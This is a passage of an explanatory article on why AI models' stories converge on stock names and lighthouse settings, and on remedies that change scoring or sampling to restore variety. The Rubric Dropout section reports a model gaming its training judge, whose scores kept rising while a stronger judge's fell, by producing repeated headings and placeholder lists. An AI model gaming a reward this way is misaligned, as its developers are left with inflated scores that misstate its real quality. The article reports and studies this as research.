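| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of a preferred and a rejected response | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for its own responses | 3,408 | 10.9% |

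(The counts for the three stages add up to 3,010, slightly less than the total Hamilton and Mimno report.)

The share also varied by dataset: it was 2.6 per cent among stories derived from real users' conversations with chatbots, but 20.4 per cent among the 1,650 stories in a dataset of requests with multiple constraints. This difference would fit the idea that writing to a checklist pushes stories toward defaults, but the prompts in the two datasets differ in other ways, and different models may have written the responses. The highest share, 22.8 per cent, was in a safety dataset with only 101 stories, so the words aren't limited to constrained writing.

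The rise from 3.0 to 10.9 per cent fits the suspicion that preferences and rewards spread the lighthouse stories, but it doesn't establish this, because nobody changed a score and observed the effect on the stories. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred response in each preference pair. If the rejected responses mentioned Elara just as often, those pairs didn't train the model to favour the name. It may also be that AI models wrote many of the responses and already tended to write about lighthouses, in which case the data would contain lighthouses regardless of what any score rewarded.

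OLMo also uses these words far more often than its training data do. "Elara" appears 108 times per million words in the post-training stories, but about 6,600 times per million in the stories OLMo wrote, a 61-fold increase. Imitation may explain some of this. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction or adult material, which a user who simply requests a story hasn't asked for, and the generic stories that remain may use "Elara" more often. That alone seems unlikely to produce a 61-fold increase, so some part of training probably amplified the pattern.

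### How a slight preference for the familiar sharpens a model's habits

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose typicality bias as the amplifier. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have met before and to think better of text that is easy to process. If the people who compare responses for a developer share this tendency, a reward model trained on their choices will learn it too, even if it learns their preferences perfectly. The paper represents the bias by adding a term to the reward:

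reward = true quality + α × log(original probability)

The original probability is the one that the starting model assigned to the response, and α is the strength of the bias. In training with a KL penalty of strength β, the exact solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward ÷ β). The bias contributes e^(α × log(original probability) ÷ β) to that factor, which is simply the original probability raised to the power α ÷ β. Combining the two powers gives:

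new probability ∝ (original probability)^γ × e^(true quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

Equally good responses keep their original proportions when there is no bias (γ = 1), but any positive bias raises γ above 1 and shifts probability from the rare responses to the common ones.

Suppose a model calls its heroine Elara in 50 per cent of stories, Mara in 30 per cent and Ruth in 20 per cent, and the name makes no difference to the quality. If α is twice β, then γ is 3. The cubes of the three probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.16, raises Elara's share to about 78 per cent and lowers Mara's to 17 and Ruth's to 5. A response that was ten times likelier than an equally good one would become a thousand times likelier. A rarer choice can still catch up if it makes the story better, but at this power it needs three times the advantage in quality it would need without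 the bias.

Fiction is especially prone to this effect because many choices in a story have several equally good options. Many names would suit a heroine, for example, so even a small bias can decide which one she gets. An arithmetic question, by contrast, usually has one right answer, and the reward for getting it right outweighs a slight preference for familiar phrasing.

To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, people tended to rate the more probable response as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. Both were base models, without post-training.

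This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they do so irrationally, because two correct answers can differ in clarity and the clearer one may also be more probable. HelpSteer's ratings are also of an assistant's answers rather than stories. The estimate of α can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. The figures therefore support the direction of the effect, but its size in real training is unknown.

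OLMo's favourite names allow a rough check. In its post-training stories, Elara is about 2.0 times as common as Elias and 5.0 times as common as Mara. In the stories OLMo writes, the ratios are 7.4 and 78. Raising the original ratios to the power 2.7 gives roughly 7 and 76, so a single value of γ fits both. But two ratios could fit by chance, and the professions don't fit. "Mayor" is nearly three times as common as "keeper" in the training stories, yet OLMo uses "keeper" more than twice as often as "mayor". Sharpening never reverses the order of two equally good options, so something else must favour keepers, perhaps that a story set in a lighthouse needs one.

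Typicality bias also can't explain how an unusual name like Elara became common, because it amplifies preferences the model already has. Judging by OLMo's pretraining data, a base model should prefer more ordinary names, and sharpening would then have filled its stories with those names instead.

### Narrow examples, borrowed text and safety training

The lead may come from the examples that models imitate before preferences or rewards play any part. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed several versions of OLMo 3 through each stage of training. They had each version answer the same prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

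| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 |

For the Think version, which reasons before answering, nearly all of the loss of variety came from imitating examples written by only two AI models. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and kept more variety at that stage, but then lost more in preference training. Because the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think version, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Still, it makes it unlikely that scoring causes all of the narrowing.

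On story prompts, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about 6.9 different ones, while the finished Think and Instruct models' answers amounted to about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, so scoring each story separately would have shown only an improvement. The Think version's vocabulary became more varied as its stories became more alike. Other versions of OLMo skipped training on examples and preferences and went straight to reinforcement learning, with rewards that didn't cover creative writing. They kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, which shows that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically narrow fiction, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

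Fine-tuning on examples doesn't always narrow a model either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that it can raise or lower a model's variety toward that of the examples. If the examples come from models that have already collapsed, the new model will reproduce their patterns. Those patterns may have come from training on human preferences, so typicality bias could still affect the new model indirectly. More direct evidence against preference training comes from Kirk and colleagues, who showed in 2024, according to *Narrative Flattening* (2026), that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the variety of a model's output compared with fine-tuning on examples.

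Overlapping training data could also explain why rival companies' models resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources, or that one model's output may end up in another's training data, though they didn't test either idea. Such overlap would explain the lighthouse more easily than the names. If all four models had simply copied the same stories, Claude should write about Elias or Elara more often than it does. Perhaps the models learned the setting from the same text, and each one's later training then made a different name more frequent.

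Hamilton and Mimno also speculate that safety training may have contributed. The post-training stories contain many copyrighted characters and a lot of crude or adult humour, but OLMo rarely writes either. If its training taught it to avoid them, it may have settled on the safest stories left, such as those about a lonely lighthouse keeper. The high share of lighthouse words in the safety dataset is consistent with this, but 101 stories are too few to settle it. Safety training might also explain why the stories are so gentle without explaining why they are so alike, since many settings besides lighthouses are inoffensive.

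Removing the lighthouse stories from the training data might not help much. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied 44,782 stories from 20 models. Without any special instructions, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had a 7.3 per cent chance of sharing a name, about the same as if the model chose from 14 equally common names. When the prompt banned the most overused names, the models began to overuse others. Banning names in a prompt isn't the same as changing the training data, but the result suggests that a model's tendency to reuse a few names is harder to remove than its preference for any particular one.

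Because OLMo's data are public, researchers could test these explanations directly. They could retrain the model without the 3,053 stories to see whether the lighthouses disappear and whether another setting replaces them. They could also keep the stories and subtract an estimate of typicality bias from the reward. If removing the stories replaced the lighthouse with an equally common mill or monastery, and correcting the reward made settings more varied, this would show that the lighthouse came from the data but became dominant because of the reward.

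## Which changes to scoring reduce the pressure toward defaults?

Even if the lighthouse came from the training data, a developer can change how stories are scored instead of finding and deleting the training stories that contain it. Researchers have tried rewarding variety, changing the rubric during training, comparing stories in pairs and consulting an expert. They have also kept the scoring the same and changed how a model writes, by banning its stock phrases or asking it for several answers at once.

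### Rewarding variety within a group of stories

A program can reward variety only if it compares several stories. One early method, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), trains a model on pairs of responses and uses the most unusual of the high-scoring responses as the preferred one. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues object in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) that DivPO measures unusualness by surface features, such as a response's probability or its word counts. In 2025, John Joon Young Chung and colleagues published DDPO, which compares meanings. It converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives more weight in training to responses whose embeddings are further, on average, from the others.

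A model rewarded for the average distance between its stories can score well without varying them much. Suppose distance is 1 minus similarity. If two of three stories are identical and the third has nothing in common with them, the distances are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. Three distinct stories, each with a similarity of 0.4 to the others, average only 0.6, so the set with the repeat gets the higher reward. Chen and colleagues propose DQO, which instead uses the determinant of the table of similarities. The determinant measures how much space the stories' embeddings span, and it is 0 for the set with the repeat and about 0.65 for the set of distinct stories. When they had models recommend a city 100 times, the model trained on average distance mostly named two cities, while the one trained on the determinant named the widest range.

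Neither measure shows whether stories differ in genre, tone or something else. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, therefore reward particular kinds of variety. Their method, DivLM, trains a base model further on passages from 150 books, then adds back 60 per cent of the parameter changes from instruction training. Adding back more made the model more reliable but less varied.

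In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes ten stories for each prompt. An AI judge, backed by a few simple rules, checks whether each story follows the prompt, is complete, and is free of remarks to the user such as "Here is your story". The quality score is the share of these three checks that the story passes, or −1 if the text is malformed. The reward is:

reward = quality, if quality is below 2/3

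reward = quality + diversity, if quality is 2/3 or more

Diversity also runs from 0 to 1, so a story that fails one check can still outscore one that passes all three. An unfinished story with a diversity of 0.9 scores 1.57, while a finished one with a diversity of 0.3 scores 1.3. In practice, the model also learned to finish its stories, and the share of complete ones rose from 73 to 98.5 per cent.

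The diversity score is the average of four marks, for genre, style, tone and names. The first three depend on how evenly the ten stories are spread across fixed categories. Tone has three categories (humorous, sombre and neutral), so an even spread would be four, three and three. If seven stories are sombre, two humorous and one neutral, each sombre story gets 0.5 for tone and each humorous one gets 0.83.

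Names have no fixed categories, so their mark depends on overlap, the share of the other nine stories that contain the same name:

name mark = (1 − average overlap)⁵

Suppose a story has two names, Elara, which is in all ten stories, and Ruth, which is in no other. The average overlap is 0.5, and the mark is about 0.03. The model could keep Elara and add eight names that appear nowhere else, which would lower the average to 0.1 and raise the mark to 0.59. To prevent this, the program limits the number it divides the total overlap by to the number of names the original model typically used. With a limit of four, the mark can't rise above 0.24 while Elara remains. Without the limit, a group of ten stories contained 62 different names on average, compared with 28 for the original model. With the limit, it contained 26, and the number of names that recurred across stories fell from 4.7 to 1.5.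 Stories without names get a neutral mark, and a length penalty stops the model from writing shorter stories.

The table compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The first three rows come from 100 test prompts. For the last two rows, three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts.

| Measure | Original model | DDPO | DQO | DivLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality checks (0 to 1) | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
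| Diversity marks (0 to 1) | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Average distance in meaning | 0.125 | 0.236 | 0.135 | 0.226 |
| Quality, human raters (1 to 5) | Not rated | 1.79 | 4.01 | 4.02 |
| Diversity, human raters (1 to 5) | Not rated | 2.95 | 2.82 | 3.87 |

Human stories for the same prompts had an average distance of 0.297, so DivLM closed more than half of the gap. DivLM was trained to raise the diversity marks, so it matters that human raters also found its sets more varied than those of its rivals. Their ratings don't measure how much the training improved on the original model. The comparison may also be unfair to DDPO, which was trained on Reddit stories and then had to write within a 700-token limit. That could partly explain why fewer than 2 per cent of its stories were complete.

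DivLM replaces one proxy with several. Its quality checks establish that a story is finished and follows the prompt, but not that it is good. Its diversity scores cover only four features, so ten stories about lighthouse keepers could still score well if the genres varied and every keeper had a different name.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same tricks at every training step. Baldo and colleagues' evolving penalties deal with this by adding criteria as flaws appear. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves out a new random selection of each prompt's criteria at every step, typically 30 to 50 per cent, and keeps at least three. It scores all the drafts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that they stay comparable.

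Suppose one draft beats its rivals only on a criterion worth 4 points, while another beats them on four criteria worth 1 point each. If the program drops each criterion half the time, both leads average 2 points. But the first draft loses its whole lead in half of the steps, and the second in only 1 step out of 16. Satisfying one criterion with a trick is therefore a less dependable way to score well than being better in many respects. Yang and colleagues offer this reasoning only as an intuition.

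In one experiment, models were trained to answer medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to a separate set of questions. Without dropout, the two scores for medical answers rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from a peak of 31.2 per cent, while the training judge's kept rising to 72, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. A difference in strictness alone would produce a steady gap, so the widening gap suggests that the model was learning to raise the training judge's scores without improving its answers.

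Dropping half the criteria reduced the damage. For the largest model, the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2 to 30.1 on the medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on the science questions. The gap between the judges narrowed from 40.3 to 38.4 points on the medical questions and from 37.2 to 29.5 on the science questions. Scores still peaked and then declined, but less steeply. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Nearly all of these figures come from single training runs.

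The answers also stayed more varied with dropout. Without it, the late answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little. This resembles a drift toward default content, although the answers were not stories. In fiction, dropout should work best against tricks that exploit one criterion, such as padding a scene with sensory detail.

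Dropping criteria at random would do less about a halo effect, because a taste that raises every mark would still raise the marks that remain. It would also drop a question about originality as often as any other. A variant that drops similar criteria together addresses a narrower problem, in which one criterion keeps rewarding a trick after a near-duplicate has been dropped. This variant raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

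### Comparing stories in pairs

In April 2026 Mazur's benchmark stopped ranking language models by scores out of 10. AI judges now read two stories that had to include the same ten elements, pick the better one and say how much better it is. A statistical model converts these judgments into a rating for each language model, after correcting for any advantage a story gets from its position in the prompt.

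This removes differences in strictness between judges. A judge who would give two stories 6 and 7 and one who would give them 8 and 9 both prefer the second story by one point. This also separates models whose marks had bunched near the top. Among the 23 models rated that month, the predicted chance of beating the rest of the pool ranged from 2 to 92 per cent.

A wide spread doesn't show that the judges are responding to quality, however. If every judge adds half a point for a familiar plot, the familiar story keeps that half-point advantage when one score is subtracted from the other. Comparing stories in pairs might even increase the effect of this preference, because two equally good stories could both have received a 9 under the old system, but a judge who has to choose may pick the familiar one every time. Pairs also don't reveal whether a model repeats itself across stories, because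 the judge still sees only one story by each model. Having people make the comparisons, as Surge AI does, changes whose taste counts but doesn't solve this problem.

The new proxy is success against a particular set of rival models. Epoch AI notes that a model's rating can change even if its stories don't, because the benchmark re-estimates ratings whenever models join or leave the pool. Epoch AI stopped updating its own record of the benchmark after the last version 1 scores because the new ratings can't be combined with the old marks.

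### Using a small amount of expert feedback

If the judge's taste is the problem, a developer could use a better judge, but reinforcement learning needs far more scores than an expert can give. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) use an expert to correct a cheaper judge during training. The model trains on the cheaper judge's scores for a while, then the expert scores and comments on some new stories, and the researchers use this feedback to update the cheaper judge before training continues. In some versions, they also check the expert's scores regularly and stop training when those scores begin to fall.

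They trained Qwen3-8B to write stories of 1,000 words, with another copy of the same model as the cheap judge. The expert was Claude Opus 4.1, standing in for a person. When the model trained directly on the expert's scores, its own score rose by 39 points out of 100, but this took more than 100,000 verdicts. The other methods recovered part of that gain:

| Cheap judge | Share of the gain recovered | Expert verdicts needed |
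|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | Only enough to decide when to stop |
| Given rubrics based on the expert's comments | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Retrained on the expert's comments and scores | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Retrained on more comments and scores | 100% | 3 times fewer |

The comments were important. A cheap judge that learned only from the expert's scores was much easier for the model to exploit.

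This method makes the expert's opinion the target, so it can only be as good as the expert. An AI expert may favor the same familiar literary effects as the weaker judge, in which case the recovered gain would partly reflect that preference. There is also direct evidence that a better judge doesn't prevent repetition. When Ye and Benton kept training with the expert's own scores, still given one story at a time, the model's output collapsed to a narrow range, and they had to choose a stopping point by hand.

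### Banning stock phrases

A developer who knows which phrases a model overuses can also block them directly. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) identifies such phrases by comparing 2,000 of a model's stories with human writing. In Gemma 3 12B's stories, the name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common as in human text.

Their sampler checks the text as the model writes it. When a banned phrase appears, the sampler returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The ban can be soft, so an essay on tapestries may still use the word "tapestry" if no other word fits. A second tool trains the model to avoid the phrases without supervision. If a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess", training makes "Elara" less likely to come next and several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya", more likely, while keeping the probabilities of other tokens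 nearly unchanged.

This training removed 83 to 92 per cent of the occurrences of banned patterns from Gemma's stories, using lists of 2,000 to 8,000 patterns. An AI judge scored the stories' writing quality at 67.8 out of 100 before the training and between 67.3 and 68.9 after it. Ordinary preference training on the same examples lowered the score to between 54.6 and 63.0. But five of the judge's six criteria concern faults such as misspelling, incoherence and repetition within a text, so the result shows that the bans did little damage to the prose, but not whether they made the stories any fresher.

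New stock phrases replace some of the old ones. Paech and colleagues expected this, and their default settings run the search a second time to catch phrases that emerge after the first bans. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 most common character names, new stock names appeared too. Gemma, for example, named 44 characters Hemlock, and a version of Gemma already trained with Antislop used Fitzwilliam 51 times.

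New favourites only partly replaced the banned names. Averaged over 19 models, the chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3 to 1.6 per cent, and most of the remaining matches came from new favourites. Another drawback of the bans was that models turned to invented names. In English stories, the share of characters whose first name appears in official records of American names fell from 52 to 20 per cent. A list of banned words is a proxy for staleness, and a model can satisfy it by writing something strange or by telling the same lighthouse story in other words.

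### Asking for several answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who traced the narrowing of models' output to typicality bias, also proposed a workaround that needs no training. In their method, Verbalized Sampling, a user asks the model for several responses with a probability for each, and a program then draws one at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this makes less likely responses accessible, whereas asking for a single response tends to return the most likely one.

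Mozo Quesada and colleagues applied the idea to names in stories. Each model wrote a story with placeholders for its characters, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and a program drew one set. The chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3 to 0.8 per cent. But when models filled in the placeholders without proposing alternatives, Elara was still the most common name for 8 of 19.

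The probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a study of how to get varied answers from models, found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for many answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8 per cent with the plain request and 87.2 per cent with probabilities. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 per cent.

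Verbalized Sampling also has no memory from one request to the next. Over 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, the name Elara stayed at 9 to 12 per cent of all characters. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore added a running count of the names already used, and had the program reject any set containing a name that made up 2 per cent or more of characters. This lowered the chance of a shared name to 0.4 per cent. The count is a proxy, and the method can push it too far. The strict version reuses names less often than human fiction does. The method also changes only the names, and the researchers don't claim that the plots became more varied.

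### Costs and human readers

The remedies differ greatly in cost, and people have read the results of only two of them.

| Remedy | Main cost | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| DivLM | Two rounds of training, with an AI judge reading every story | Three per set of stories |
| Rubric Dropout | No extra verdicts from the judge | None |
| Pairwise ratings in Mazur's benchmark | More comparisons whenever a model joins | None |
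| Antislop | Output 69 to 96 per cent slower, or a round of training | None |
| Verbalized Sampling with a count of names | 3.3 times as many tokens per story | Three, for 44 pairs |
| Expert feedback | Thousands of expert verdicts | None |

Expert feedback would be the most expensive change if real experts provided it. The version that gave rubrics to the cheap judge used about 3,000 verdicts. If a person needed ten minutes to read each story and write comments, that would take 500 hours, and recovering the whole gain would take several thousand hours. Antislop was slowest with a list of 8,000 banned patterns, which Paech and colleagues consider more than most users would need.

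In the test of names, one of the researchers and two students compared the stories without knowing which method had produced which. They found the names more natural with the strict count in 6 of the 8 pairs where a majority had a preference, but the original story more creative in 7 of 10. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from chance.

The readers' only statistically significant preference was for a different remedy, in which an AI reviewer checks each story for overused names and asks the model to revise it. In 8 of 9 decided pairs, they would rather read the revised story than the original. A split this uneven would occur 3.9 per cent of the time if they had no real preference. But the readers answered three questions about each of three pairings of methods, and one of those nine results could easily be this strong by chance.
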